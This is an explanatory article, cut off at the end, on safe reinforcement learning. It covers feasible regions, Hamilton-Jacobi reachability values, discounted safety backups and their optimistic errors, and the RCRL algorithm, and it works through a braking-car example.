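# Safe reinforcement learning with learned worst-case violation values, and what random transitions do to it

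## States that are safe now and states that can stay safe

Safe reinforcement learning studies systems that learn by trial and error and must respect limits while they act, such as a robot arm that must not strike a person or a car that must not hit the vehicle in front. One family of methods estimates, for every situation, how badly the system will break a limit at the worst moment still to come. Most of the definitions and proofs behind these methods assume that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Slipping tyres and gusts of wind can change the result, so it matters how much of the theory depends on this assumption.

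In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (the system that learns) is in a state s at each time step. The state is a list of numbers that describes the situation. For a car driving straight at a wall, the gap d and the speed v are enough. The agent chooses an action a, here how hard to brake, using a rule called its policy π. The change to the next state s' is called a transition. If the car is moving at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², then a tenth of a second later it is about 2 m nearer the wall and 0.8 m/s slower. The agent also receives a reward r at each step, a number that scores the step and might, for instance, be lower when the car brakes harshly.

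A value function V(s) gives the total reward that the agent can expect from state s onward under its policy, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The value of a state therefore equals the reward now plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over next states if there are several. Temporal-difference learning uses this relation to train an estimate of V. After each observed step from s to s' with reward r, it moves V(s) a little toward the target r + γV(s'). It learns from observed steps alone, without a formula for the dynamics.

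### What a limit on expected cost permits

The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Each state carries a cost c(s) as well as a reward, and the agent has to

maximise E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t)] ≤ η,

where E is the average over starting states and over anything random, and η is a budget that the designer sets. A common choice is a cost of 1 in any state that breaks the constraint and 0 everywhere else.

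Suppose η = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, with ten steps per second and runs that end at a crash. A policy that drives into the wall after 30 seconds in every run has an expected cost of 0.99^300, or about 0.049, so it satisfies the constraint. Without the discount, if all starting states are equally likely, a policy that always crashes from one in twenty of them and never from the others has an expected cost of exactly 0.05, which also satisfies it. This is the main criticism of the CMDP in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which argues that the CMDP spreads the danger of one moment over a whole trajectory, whereas a car has to keep its distance at every moment.

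The complaint about sums applies mainly when the budget η is positive. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two demands coincide when η = 0, since non-negative costs sum to zero only if every cost is zero. Even then, a cost of 0 or 1 does not distinguish a near miss from an empty road. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, note that this signal also becomes sparse as the policy improves, because violations become rare.

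With graded costs, a limit on the worst step also limits the discounted sum, but a limit on the sum does little to limit the worst step. If no single step costs more than D, the discounted sum cannot exceed D/(1 − γ), so a limit of 0.1 per step with γ = 0.99 guarantees a total of at most 10. *MDPO* (2026), a paper on learning under several constraints at once, uses this bound to show when a limit on the worst step implies the limit on the sum. However, a total of 10 can also come from one step that costs 10, followed by steps that cost nothing.

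Hao and colleagues also trained four expected-cost methods on a braking-car task and checked each final policy from the same 15 starting states against the physical stopping condition. Three of the four policies violated the condition from at least one starting state. The fourth, trained with constrained policy optimization, stayed feasible from all 15, but its task cost was on average 39.44% above the optimum, compared with 1.05% for the method that Hao and colleagues propose. The test covers one simple task and was run by the designers of a competing method. The fourth policy's result shows that a limit on expected cost can produce a safe policy, but such a limit does not guarantee one.

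### Safe set and feasible region

The alternative begins with a constraint function h, which assigns a number to each state. The constraint holds when h(s) ≤ 0 and is broken when h(s) > 0. For the car, we can use h(s) = −d, where d is the gap to the wall, so h is negative while there is a gap and positive once the car is past the face of the wall. The safe set contains all states with h(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint holds now, whether or not it will hold later.

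If the car travels at 20 m/s and its brakes can deliver at most 8 m/s², its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 8) = 400/16 = 25 m. At a gap of 20 m, h = −20 is well below zero and no violation has occurred yet, but the driver can no longer avoid the wall. Even under full braking from that moment, the car hits it about 1.4 seconds later at roughly 9 m/s. Roboticists call such situations inevitable collision states. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on mobile robots, explains the term with the same kind of example.

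Two further sets separate the doomed states from the others. The feasible region of a policy π contains the states from which π never breaks the constraint. The largest feasible region contains the states from which at least one policy never does. A policy that brakes at only 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so its own region is much smaller than the largest one:

| Gap at 20 m/s | h(s) | In the safe set? | In the largest feasible region? | In the region of the gentle policy? |
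|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | −60 | yes | yes | yes |
| 30 m | −30 | yes | yes | no |
| 20 m | −20 | yes | no | no |

The policy's region lies inside the largest feasible region, which lies inside the safe set. In the 30 m row, a crash would be caused by the policy, so training can prevent it, but no amount of training helps at 20 m. The boundary of the largest feasible region depends on the car as well as the road. Yang and colleagues use a car that can brake at 10 m/s², and for that car, 20 m/s at a gap of 20 m is exactly on the boundary.

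Checking the constraint only a short way into the future is not a reliable substitute for these regions. Under full braking from a gap of 20 m, the doomed car covers 16 m in the next second, so a controller that looks one second ahead finds a plan with no collision. Yang and colleagues measured this effect with model predictive control, which plans a short stretch of the future, carries out the first action and then plans again. With a short look-ahead, some trajectories that began inside the largest feasible region still ended in a crash because the controller braked too late. With a look-ahead of ten steps of 0.1 seconds each, this mistake almost disappeared in their test. No fixed number of steps is right in general, because the time needed to stop grows with speed. The car travelling at 20 m/s needs 2.5 seconds.

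They also followed a reinforcement learning policy through training on the same task. After 10 iterations its feasible region was small, and starting at high speed led to violations. By iteration 10,000 the region had grown to nearly match the optimal controller's. Because a policy's feasible region changes during training, a learner that relies on it has to keep re-estimating it.

These sets have other names in the literature. Yu and colleagues write "feasible set" and "largest feasible set". Yang and colleagues write "endlessly feasible region", to distinguish it from an "initially feasible" one, in which a policy only has to meet the constraint the designer imposed for the next few steps. Some earlier work on CMDPs that they cite calls a state feasible if the cumulative cost from it stays within budget, which is a different and weaker property.

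### Randomness in the policy and in the environment

So far each state and action has led to exactly one next state, which means the transitions are deterministic. Transitions are random, or stochastic, when the same state and action can lead to different next states with fixed probabilities. Yu and colleagues assume that every transition has probability 0 or 1, which makes transitions deterministic, and call this "a reasonable assumption in safe control problems".

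Policies can be random as well as transitions, and the two kinds of randomness are easy to confuse because they can produce identical trajectories. Suppose that on a dry road the driver chooses at random every tenth of a second, braking at 8 m/s² with probability 0.9 and at 4 m/s² with probability 0.1. Now suppose the driver always brakes fully, but scattered ice makes the tyres deliver the same two decelerations with the same probabilities. From a gap of 30 m, both cars have the same small chance of hitting the wall, which happens when too many steps are weak.

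The largest feasible regions of the two roads differ. On the dry road, a better policy is to stop choosing actions at random, which makes every gap of 25 m or more feasible. On the icy road, no policy can remove the chance of a long run of slips, so the car needs a gap of about 50 m to be certain of never breaking the constraint, however unlikely such a run is. If certainty isn't required, a yes-or-no region is no longer enough, and we have to give the probability of staying safe.

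The distinction helps in interpreting the guarantees that papers offer. Hao and colleagues define a policy's feasible set by the condition that the car stays safe with probability one. The probability covers only randomness in the policy, because the dynamics in their setting are deterministic. Deterministic dynamics are the usual assumption. In their survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) sort 14 works by the kind of noise each one handles. Seven learn without a model of the dynamics, and five of those assume no noise.

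### From viability theory to learned values

The concept of the largest feasible region predates its use in reinforcement learning. It is the central object of viability theory, where it is called the viability kernel. This branch of mathematics, which dates from 1976 and which Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book, studies systems that must remain within given bounds. The viability kernel is the set of starting states from which at least one future course stays within the bounds forever. The theory also has an invariance kernel, the set of states from which every possible course stays within the bounds, which is the natural notion when nobody controls the system.

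Control engineers approached the same set by working backward from failure. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which a disturbance (an input the agent does not control) can force the system into failure within a given time, whatever the agent does. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin showed in 2005 that the sign of a value function determines which states are in this tube, and that the function solves a partial differential equation (recounted in Weekly and Bayen, 2026, *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*). The value at a state is essentially the worst future violation. As the time horizon grows, the set of states outside the tube approaches the set of states that can stay safe forever.

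The classical computation uses a grid of states, which for a car covers all gaps and speeds. Without disturbances, a simplified version only identifies which states make a crash unavoidable. It first marks the points where the car has already crashed. It then marks every point from which all available actions lead to marked points, and repeats this step until a full pass adds none. The unmarked points approximate the largest feasible region. The full method stores a number at each point instead of a mark, which shows both whether the car can avoid a crash from there and by what margin.

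For two state variables, this takes little computation. With 101 points per variable, the grid has 10,201 points, and 100 passes with 11 braking levels take about 11 million look-ups. But the number of points grows as 101^n for n variables, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives more than 10^8 points for four variables and more than 10^12 for six, where one number per point already fills several terabytes. According to Ganai and colleagues, practical grid computations have stopped at six dimensions. In the works they survey, methods that exploit special structure, such as dynamics that split into smaller independent parts, have handled up to ten.

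Faster hardware raises the limit very little. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that can recompute the tube while a robot is moving. It solves a four-dimensional problem in 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable. At 51 points per variable it takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times the length of one cycle for a controller running at 30 cycles per second. They state that the exponential growth is unchanged, and they recommend decomposition or learned approximations above four dimensions.

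A neural network can store the value function in its weights instead of on a grid. Training adjusts the weights using sampled states, so neither memory nor computation has to grow as 101^n. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) reports results on benchmark problems of up to 80 dimensions. However, a grid solution converges to the true answer as the grid becomes finer, while a low training error at sampled states does not guarantee accuracy at the states in between. Errors matter most near the boundary. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* points out that even a small error there can flip the sign of the value, so that a doomed state counts as safe.

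## The worst future violation as a value function

Marking doomed states on a grid and training a neural network are two ways to compute the same function, which gives the largest value of h still to come from each state. Suppose a deterministic policy π starts in s_0 = s and then passes through s_1, s_2 and so on. The violation value of s under π is

V_h^π(s) = max{h(s_0), h(s_1), h(s_2), …}.

If V_h^π(s) ≤ 0, no state on the trajectory violates the constraint, so s belongs to the feasible region of π. If V_h^π(s) > 0, a violation will happen. V_h*(s) is the smallest value of V_h^π(s) over all policies, and the states with V_h*(s) ≤ 0 form the largest feasible region.

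For the braking car, with h(s) = −d, we can write the value down directly. Under constant braking at b m/s², the car is closest to the wall when it stops, so its violation value is the stopping distance minus the gap, v²/(2b) − d. At 20 m/s, full braking (8 m/s²) and gentle braking (4 m/s²) give:

| Gap | h(s) | V_h under gentle braking | V_h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | −60 | −10 | −35 |
| 30 m | −30 | +20 | −5 |
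| 20 m | −20 | +30 | +5 |

The signs give the same yes-or-no answers as before, and the sizes give the margin in metres. A value of −5 means the car stops 5 m short of the wall, and +5 means it would need 5 m more room to stop. The formula calculates the car's position as if it could continue past the face of the wall.

### The recursion, one step at a time

Temporal-difference learning needs a relation between the value of a state and the value of the next one. To find it, separate the first term from the rest:

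V_h^π(s) = max{h(s_0), max{h(s_1), h(s_2), …}}.

The inner maximum runs over the states from s_1 onward. Because the policy is fixed and the transitions are deterministic, a car that arrives in s_1 continues exactly like a car that starts there. The inner maximum is therefore V_h^π(s_1), and with s' for the next state,

V_h^π(s) = max{h(s), V_h^π(s')}.

Yu and colleagues call this the self-consistency condition. It matches the relation for rewards, except that a maximum replaces the sum.

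For the best policy, the choice splits into a first action a and everything that follows. The term h(s) depends on neither. Since max{h(s), x} never falls when x rises, the best policy makes x, the worst violation from s' onward, as small as it can. From s' that smallest value is V_h*(s'), so

V_h*(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V_h*(s')}.

This is the safety Bellman equation. It also gives a policy, which takes the action with the lowest V_h*(s') at every step. Along the resulting trajectory, V_h* never rises and h(s_t) is never above V_h*(s_t), so no later value of h exceeds the V_h* of the starting state. If there are finitely many actions, this one policy is as safe as possible from every state. Yu and colleagues point out that such a policy always minimizes the violation, without regard to the task.

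To pick an action from V_h*, an agent has to know which s' each action leads to. The state-action version removes that need. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, define Q_h*(s, a) as the worst violation when the agent takes action a now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It satisfies

Q_h*(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a' of Q_h*(s', a')},

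and V_h*(s) is the smallest Q_h*(s, a) over the actions. Take the car at a gap of 26 m and 20 m/s, with 0.1 seconds per step. Full braking has Q_h* = −1. Half braking for one step has −0.01, which leaves a margin of one centimetre. Coasting for one step has +1, because the car then has a gap of 24 m and still needs 25 m. An agent that has learned these three numbers can rule out coasting without a formula for the car's motion.

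### Why repeated backups can get stuck

The obvious way to solve the safety Bellman equation is to guess a value for every state, compute the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. This works if the first guess is h. After k repetitions, the estimate is the smallest worst violation the agent can achieve over the next k steps, and the estimates rise toward V_h*. A grid solver can always start from h. A neural network starts from random weights and makes new errors throughout training, so it needs a method that recovers from a bad estimate.

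The undiscounted equation has many solutions. If c is any constant at or above the largest value of h, then setting V(s) = c everywhere gives max{h(s), min V(s')} = max{h(s), c} = c, so repeated backups keep returning the same wrong answer. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) make this point with the opposite sign convention in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, and conclude that the classical method depends on a specific starting guess.

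The problem can also be local. A car parked 5 m from the wall stays where it is, so s' = s and the equation becomes V = max{−5, V}, which holds for every V ≥ −5. If the estimate for the parked car is +3, no number of backups will lower it. The error also spreads to states that lead to this one. Under full braking, the car at 30 m and 20 m/s stops in this same spot, so its value also becomes +3 and a feasible state is classified as infeasible.

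False solutions of the equation err on the side of caution because they never underestimate the worst future violation. Under any solution V, always moving to the next state s' with the lowest V(s') gives a trajectory on which V never rises and h never exceeds V. V(s) is therefore at least the worst violation on that trajectory, and hence at least V_h*(s). The true value function is the smallest solution, and an agent that uses a larger one may find no feasible states at all. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) states that dynamic programming on a grid can solve the equation, but temporal-difference learning is not guaranteed to recover the solution.

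### The discounted backup

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, changed the equation so that learning methods could solve it. Their backup replaces V(s) with

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), min over a of V(s')}.

At γ = 1 this is the undiscounted backup. When γ is below 1, every update includes a fraction of h(s), which pulls the estimate toward the actual constraint. For the parked car with γ = 0.9, an estimate of +3 falls to 2.2 after one backup, is below zero after five, and then approaches the correct value of −5.

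To show that this works for every starting guess, we apply the backup to two estimates, V and W, whose largest difference at any state is D.

1. The term (1 − γ)h(s) is the same in both results and cancels.
2. The minima over actions differ by at most D. The action that is best under W has, under V, a value of at most min W + D, so min V ≤ min W + D, and the same argument works with V and W exchanged.
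3. Taking the maximum of each minimum with the same number h(s) cannot increase the difference.
4. The factor γ reduces the remaining difference to at most γD.

A contraction is a map that shrinks all differences by a fixed factor below 1. It has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly from any starting point converges to that fixed point. Reducing an initial error to 1% of its size takes up to 44 passes over all states at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999.

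In temporal-difference learning, the target for Q_h(s, a) becomes (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), min Q_h(s', a')}. The method has uses beyond its first application. For example, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) builds a driving system on a discounted backup of this kind and proves the same contraction property.

On small problems, Fisac and colleagues checked values from Q-learning, which learns Q with a table or a network, against analytic and numerical solutions. They then learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. For an 18-dimensional system, a grid with 101 points per variable would need more than 10^36 points, so there is no grid solution to check the learned set against. The larger experiments therefore show only that the method still runs and produces usable policies.

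*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) uses a yes-or-no value and a backup that is not a contraction, instead of discounting. The discounted form has become the usual choice because it requires changing only one line of existing reinforcement learning code, the training target.

Several papers interpret γ as the probability that an episode continues after each step. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the equation to humanoid robots, does the same and adds that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1. This interpretation is helpful but slightly inexact. Suppose h is 0 now, −1 at the next step and +1 from then on. With γ = 0.9, the worst violation before the episode randomly ends averages 0.81, but the backup gives 0.72. The backup averages over the possible endings of the rest of the episode before taking the maximum with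 h(s), which can only lower the result.

### What discounting costs

The fixed point of the discounted backup is not V_h*. To measure the difference, take a doomed state from which h stays at −1 for N steps and then becomes +1 for good, whatever the agent does. The true violation value is +1. Working backward from the violation, the discounted values are:

- at the violation: (1 − γ) + γ = 1
- one step before: −(1 − γ) + γ × 1 = −1 + 2γ
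- two steps before: −(1 − γ) + γ(−1 + 2γ) = −1 + 2γ²
- N steps before: −1 + 2γ^N

The sign is correct only while γ^N is above one half. At γ = 0.9, the value is +0.06 for N = 6 and −0.04 for N = 7, so the doomed state appears feasible from seven steps out. At γ = 0.99, the sign becomes wrong at N = 69. With ten steps per second, these limits correspond to 0.7 and 6.9 seconds of warning.

A graded h changes the numbers but not the problem. For the car at 20 m/s, full braking remains the best action under discounting, and we can add up the discounted value along its path:

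| γ | Value at a gap of 20 m (true value +5) | Smallest gap that appears feasible at 20 m/s (true limit 25 m) | N from which the −1/+1 state appears feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −8.3 | 11.7 m | 7 |
| 0.99 | +2.9 | 22.9 m | 69 |
| 0.999 | +4.8 | 24.8 m | 693 |

At γ = 0.9, the car that is 20 m from the wall and certain to hit it has a value well below zero. Even at γ = 0.99, the safe region extends about two metres too close to the wall, and a car that relies on it will start to brake too late.

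The discounted backup never overestimates the true worst violation, because each update mixes h(s) with a maximum that is at least as large as h(s). The discounted region therefore contains every feasible state and, in general, some states from which a violation is unavoidable. Discounting ensures convergence, but its errors are on the unsafe side, whereas the false solutions of the undiscounted equation were too cautious.

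### Raising γ and shifting the threshold

The most common remedy is to start training with a low γ and raise it. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, used a schedule that starts at 0.8 and halves the distance to 1 after every twentieth of the training, up to a cap of 0.999999. At that cap, the value of the −1/+1 state would have the right sign for a violation up to about 693,000 steps ahead. They report that when γ started at 0.99, convergence became extremely slow and the network could not learn the value function well. This fits the contraction rate, since each pass at high γ removes little of the initial error, but a network that has learned the solution for one γ starts close to the solution for the next. They trained some of their simpler tasks at a fixed 0.9999, so the schedule isn't always necessary.

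A higher γ moves the limit further away but never removes it. The alternative is to keep γ and demand a value well below zero before a state counts as feasible. Akametalu and colleagues worked out how far below. Their discounting differs a little from the version above. Let L be a bound on the size of h. They add L to h so that it is never negative, discount the result, and subtract L at the end:

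V(s) = min over policies of max over t of γ^t(h(s_t) + L) − L.

The shift is needed because multiplying a negative h by γ^t moves it toward zero, which would make distant safe states count as worse than near ones. The shifted version is also a contraction with factor γ, and for the −1/+1 state with L = 1 it gives the same −1 + 2γ^N.

If the worst moment always comes within T steps, a doomed state has a discounted value of at least −L(1 − γ^T), so an agent that accepts only states with values below this threshold never accepts a doomed one. With L = 1, γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the threshold is −0.63. The agent correctly rejects a doomed state 100 steps from its violation, which has a value of −0.27, but it also rejects a safe state where h stays at −0.5 forever. To set this threshold, the designer has to know T, which depends on the dynamics that the agent is supposed to learn.

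Akametalu and colleagues tested both thresholds on a point that moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay within limits on position and speed. With a time bound of 2 and discount rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per unit of time, the shifted thresholds are −0.18L and −0.33L. The zero threshold gave a region that contained the known safe set, and the shifted threshold gave a region inside it. The two regions were closer together at the lower discount rate. Starting the iteration from zero everywhere instead of from the constraint function changed the solution by at most 0.0003, as expected for a contraction.

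Xue and colleagues prove a related bound for a learner that has recorded data and a learned model of the dynamics. For an infeasible state whose worst moment lies t steps ahead, the discounted Q_h is at least

(1 − γ^t)h_min + γ^t E[h(s_t)] − γ^t t K δ,

where h_min is the lowest possible value of h, δ measures the error of the model, and K limits how strongly the average of h responds to such errors. If the model is exact, the last term vanishes, and with h_min = −1 and h(s_t) = +1 the bound is again −1 + 2γ^t.

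Their paper also proves that Q_h is positive for every infeasible state if γ is "large enough", provided that each such state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps H and the true dynamics are among the learned models. γ has to exceed 0.9931 for H = 100 and 0.9993 for H = 1,000. Xue and colleagues shorten t instead, and label states close to a violation as unsafe too.

The bound also suggests increasing the value assigned to a violation. At γ = 0.99, raising it from +1 to +10 keeps the doomed state's value positive until N = 238 instead of 68. Another option is to move the threshold. If h takes only the values −1 and +1, every feasible state has a discounted value of exactly −1 and every doomed state has a higher one, so a threshold just above −1 separates them at any γ. But the difference is 2γ^N, which is only about 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and N = 300, so a network's error must be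 smaller than that for the separation to help.

### Formulations that keep the sign

The error is optimistic because an episode that ends early counts as one that stayed safe. Hsu and colleagues study a task in which an early end counts as failure. The agent has to reach a target without breaking the constraint on the way, a combination known as a reach-avoid problem. With a second function l that is at most zero inside the target, their undiscounted equation is

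V(s) = max{h(s), min{l(s), min over a of V(s')}}.

The inner minimum counts the agent as successful once it is in the target, and the outer maximum cancels that success if the constraint was already broken. In the discounted version, the term with weight 1 − γ is max{l(s), h(s)}, which is positive unless the agent is in the target and safe at that moment. Hsu and colleagues prove that the resulting set lies inside the true one for every γ and grows toward it as γ approaches 1. The guarantee covers only the way to the target, so a designer who wants lasting safety has to choose a target in which the agent can remain safe. For the braking car, standing still in front of the wall would be suitable.

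The theorem describes the exact solution, which learned networks do not reach. Hsu and colleagues measured how often the network predicted success and the learned policy then failed. This false-success rate was 6.6% or 7.9% for a simulated vehicle with three state variables, depending on how sharply the vehicle could turn. It was 20% for a lunar lander with six variables and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two vehicles. With errors this large, the network's approximation matters more than the choice between the two discounted formulas.

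In *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) return to a discounted sum of costs. They object that the backup of Fisac and colleagues lacks an exact link to the reachable set, and that the version of Akametalu and colleagues is exact only in the limit without discounting. Their value sums a running cost that is zero outside a given set and strictly negative inside it. Because discount weights are positive, they cannot turn a negative total into zero or the reverse, so at any discount rate the value is negative exactly at the states from which the system can enter the set. Solanki and colleagues prove this for a controller that steers into the set, and state that the avoiding case follows when the controller maximises instead. With the signs reversed, the avoiding case is the limit on expected cost with a budget of zero. Yang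 and colleagues had already found that the sum and the worst-case demand coincide at that budget.

The remaining proofs connect this value to both fields. The value is the only bounded solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, in a generalised sense that allows kinks. The matching discrete-time Bellman backup is a contraction, and its fixed point converges to the continuous solution as the time steps shrink. All of this assumes deterministic dynamics.

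The experiments use a point on a line with two possible accelerations. On a grid of 501 × 501 points, the new value was strictly negative everywhere inside the region found by the classical method. Solanki and colleagues then trained a network with temporal-difference learning and compared it with a numerical solution on 201 × 201 points. With steps of 0.05 time units and γ of about 0.95, the largest error was 0.1006 and the mean error was 0.0215. At that γ, the backup of Fisac and colleagues would give the −1/+1 state the wrong sign from 14 steps onward.

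The exact sign is hard to use in practice, because the value is zero at every state outside the reachable region and only slightly negative just inside it. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary cannot be read off numerically, and they drew it from the classical solution instead. A cost five time units ahead enters the sum at 0.7% of its size, so a small error in the network can hide it. Because the value is zero everywhere outside the region, it also lacks the margin in metres that V_h gave for the car. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes another contraction that is meant to leave the reachable set unchanged, and reports that the zero level matched the classical solution in its experiments. For systems with four and six state variables, Solanki and colleagues report that the training losses fell, but they do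 not compare the results with a known reachable set.

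## Training for reward inside the feasible region

A policy that only minimizes V_h ignores the task. With h = −d, the car brakes fully even with 500 m of empty road ahead, because stopping sooner leaves a larger gap. The car needs to take the safest action only at the edge of the feasible region and can pursue reward elsewhere. Some earlier methods train a safe policy and a reward-seeking policy and switch between them. In reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), Yu and colleagues train a single policy for both purposes, with V_h as the constraint.

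### A price on danger in each state

RCRL looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[V^π(s) · 1(s ∈ S_f) − V_h^π(s) · 1(s ∉ S_f)]
subject to V_h^π(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s in S_f.

Here S_f is the largest feasible region, E is the average over starting states, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the policy starts inside S_f, it must collect as much reward as it can without ever violating the constraint. If it starts outside S_f, a violation is certain, so reward no longer counts and the policy only has to minimize the worst violation.

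The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, which weights the penalty for breaking a constraint. Training raises λ while the policy breaks the constraint and lowers it while the policy satisfies it with a margin. A CMDP needs only one multiplier because it limits one average. RCRL has a separate constraint for every feasible starting state, so its multiplier is a function λ(s), which a neural network represents.

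Nobody knows S_f in advance, so an agent can't train on this objective directly. Yu and colleagues replace it with a surrogate Lagrangian,

min over π, max over λ of E[−V^π(s) + λ(s)V_h^π(s)],

which averages over all starting states and does not contain the region. To see how the multiplier takes over the job of sorting the states, let the car travel at 20 m/s and let the driver choose one braking rate b, up to 8 m/s², for the whole stop. The passengers are most comfortable at 4 m/s², so the reward is −(b − 4)². The violation value is 200/b − d, and for each gap d the surrogate becomes (b − 4)² + λ(200/b − d).

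- At 60 m, braking at 4 m/s² gives V_h = −10. The multiplier falls to zero and the car brakes at the comfortable rate.
- At 30 m, the comfortable rate gives V_h = +20, so the multiplier rises. It settles at about 1.19, where the best rate is 6.67 m/s² and V_h is exactly zero.
- At 20 m, V_h is at least +5 whatever the driver does, so the multiplier rises without end. Once it passes 2.56, the best choice is full braking.

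To stop this endless rise, Yu and colleagues cap the multiplier at a large number λ_max. They prove that the surrogate's solution approaches the original one as λ_max grows, if each problem has a single best solution. The proof assumes that the action in each state can be chosen independently, but a neural network shares its weights between states. What it learns for doomed states can therefore change its behaviour in feasible ones, and a larger cap gives the doomed states more influence on the average.

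### Four networks at three speeds

The algorithm trains a reward critic Q, a violation critic Q_h, the policy and the multiplier. The target for Q_h is the discounted backup with the current policy's next action in place of the minimum over actions:

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), Q_h(s', π(s'))}.

Q_h therefore describes the feasible region of the current policy, not the largest one.

The two critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all, so the critics can adjust to each change in the policy before it changes much more, and the multiplier responds to a policy that has nearly settled. Each learning rate must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares over the updates k, and the ratios of policy rate to critic rate and of multiplier rate to policy rate must shrink to zero. The rates k^−0.6, k^−0.8 and k^−1 meet these conditions, but they separate slowly.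 After a million updates, the policy rate is still about 6% of the critic rate.

The experiments only approximate this schedule. In the quadrotor test described below, the critic's learning rate starts at five times the policy's, but both end at 0.000001, so the ratio falls when the schedule requires it to rise. Updating the policy only once for every four critic updates keeps some separation. In the version for Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the critic and policy use the same learning rate throughout. Yu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a finite training run can't meet the conditions exactly.

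### How RCRL performed

In the first experiment, a point moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 0.5, and its position and velocity must both stay between −5 and 5. The learned feasible region closely matched the known answer, a numerical solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi problem.

In the second experiment, a simulated quadrotor follows a circle of radius 1 centred at a height of 1, but must stay between heights 0.5 and 1.5. Two thirds of the circle lie outside this band, so the reward encourages violations. Over five training runs, RCRL reached zero violations and followed the circle closely where the band allowed it. Two methods that handle safety through expected cost or a fixed penalty collected more reward but broke the limits. A control barrier function, a hand-designed rule that restricts how fast the system may approach the boundary, also avoided violations. However, under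 this rule the whole band counted as unsafe whenever the quadrotor moved vertically at speed 1, and the resulting policy flew only sideways.

These results support the method, but the test of the final policy was small. Each evaluation used four starting positions, all chosen so that hovering would keep the quadrotor safe. A policy can stay safe from all four and still fail from a state near the edge of the feasible region, such as just below the ceiling and moving upward.

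In the Safety Gym tasks, the agent receives 76 or 112 sensor readings instead of the exact state. RCRL had the lowest violation rates of the methods compared on these tasks, with similar or better reward. Yu and colleagues show these results as training curves, without a table of final violation counts.

They also state that the method aims at safety after training has converged. RCRL explores the boundary of the feasible region, which leads to more violations early in training. These violations may not matter in a simulator, but each one could be a crash on a physical car.

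### What the convergence proof needs

Yu and colleagues prove that the learned policy converges, with probability one, to a locally optimal policy. They also prove that if the starting states cover the largest feasible region, any policy that satisfies the RCRL constraint has that region as its feasible region. Together, these results guarantee that training finds the largest feasible region only if several premises hold, and each can fail separately.

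V_h assumes deterministic transitions because it takes its maximum over a single trajectory, but on the icy road a policy can produce many trajectories from the same start. The algorithm would still converge, because averaging over next states preserves the contraction, but a value of zero or less would no longer guarantee that every run is safe. The training target averages over next states after taking the maximum, while the contraction proof averages before taking it. The two formulas agree when there is only one next state and can differ otherwise.

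Training episodes need to start from states that cover the feasible region, because the constraint applies only to possible starting states. If every episode begins at 20 m/s with a gap of 60 m, a policy that always brakes at 4 m/s² satisfies the constraint, even though it would crash if the gap were 30 m. Yu and colleagues suggest sampling starting states uniformly from the safe set, which contains the largest feasible region. This is possible in a simulator, but with a real car it would mean starting some episodes in states where a crash is already unavoidable.

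**Exact values.** The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and critics that converge to the true values of the current policy. A neural network on a continuous state space satisfies neither assumption. Even with perfect learning, the proof has a gap, because it treats the limit of the discounted backup as V_h^π, and discounting can make that limit lower. The constraint therefore counts the car at 30 m as safe even when it brakes slightly too weakly.

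Suppose a car can pass an obstacle safely on the left but scrapes a barrier if it passes on the right. If the policy currently passes on the right and small steering changes only make the scrape worse, gradient descent stops there. The multiplier rises to its cap, and the policy keeps violating the constraint even though the state is feasible. The result about the largest region does not apply here, because it covers only policies that satisfy the constraint.

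**Separated learning speeds.** If the multiplier changes as fast as the policy, it keeps rising at the 30 m gap while the car is still learning to brake harder. It can pass 1.19 and reach 2.56, where the car brakes fully and stops 5 m short of the wall. V_h is then negative, so the multiplier falls, and the car may return to braking too gently. The theorem rules out endless cycles of this kind only when the learning speeds are separated, and even then it does not cover the policies produced during training.

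### Feasible policy iteration

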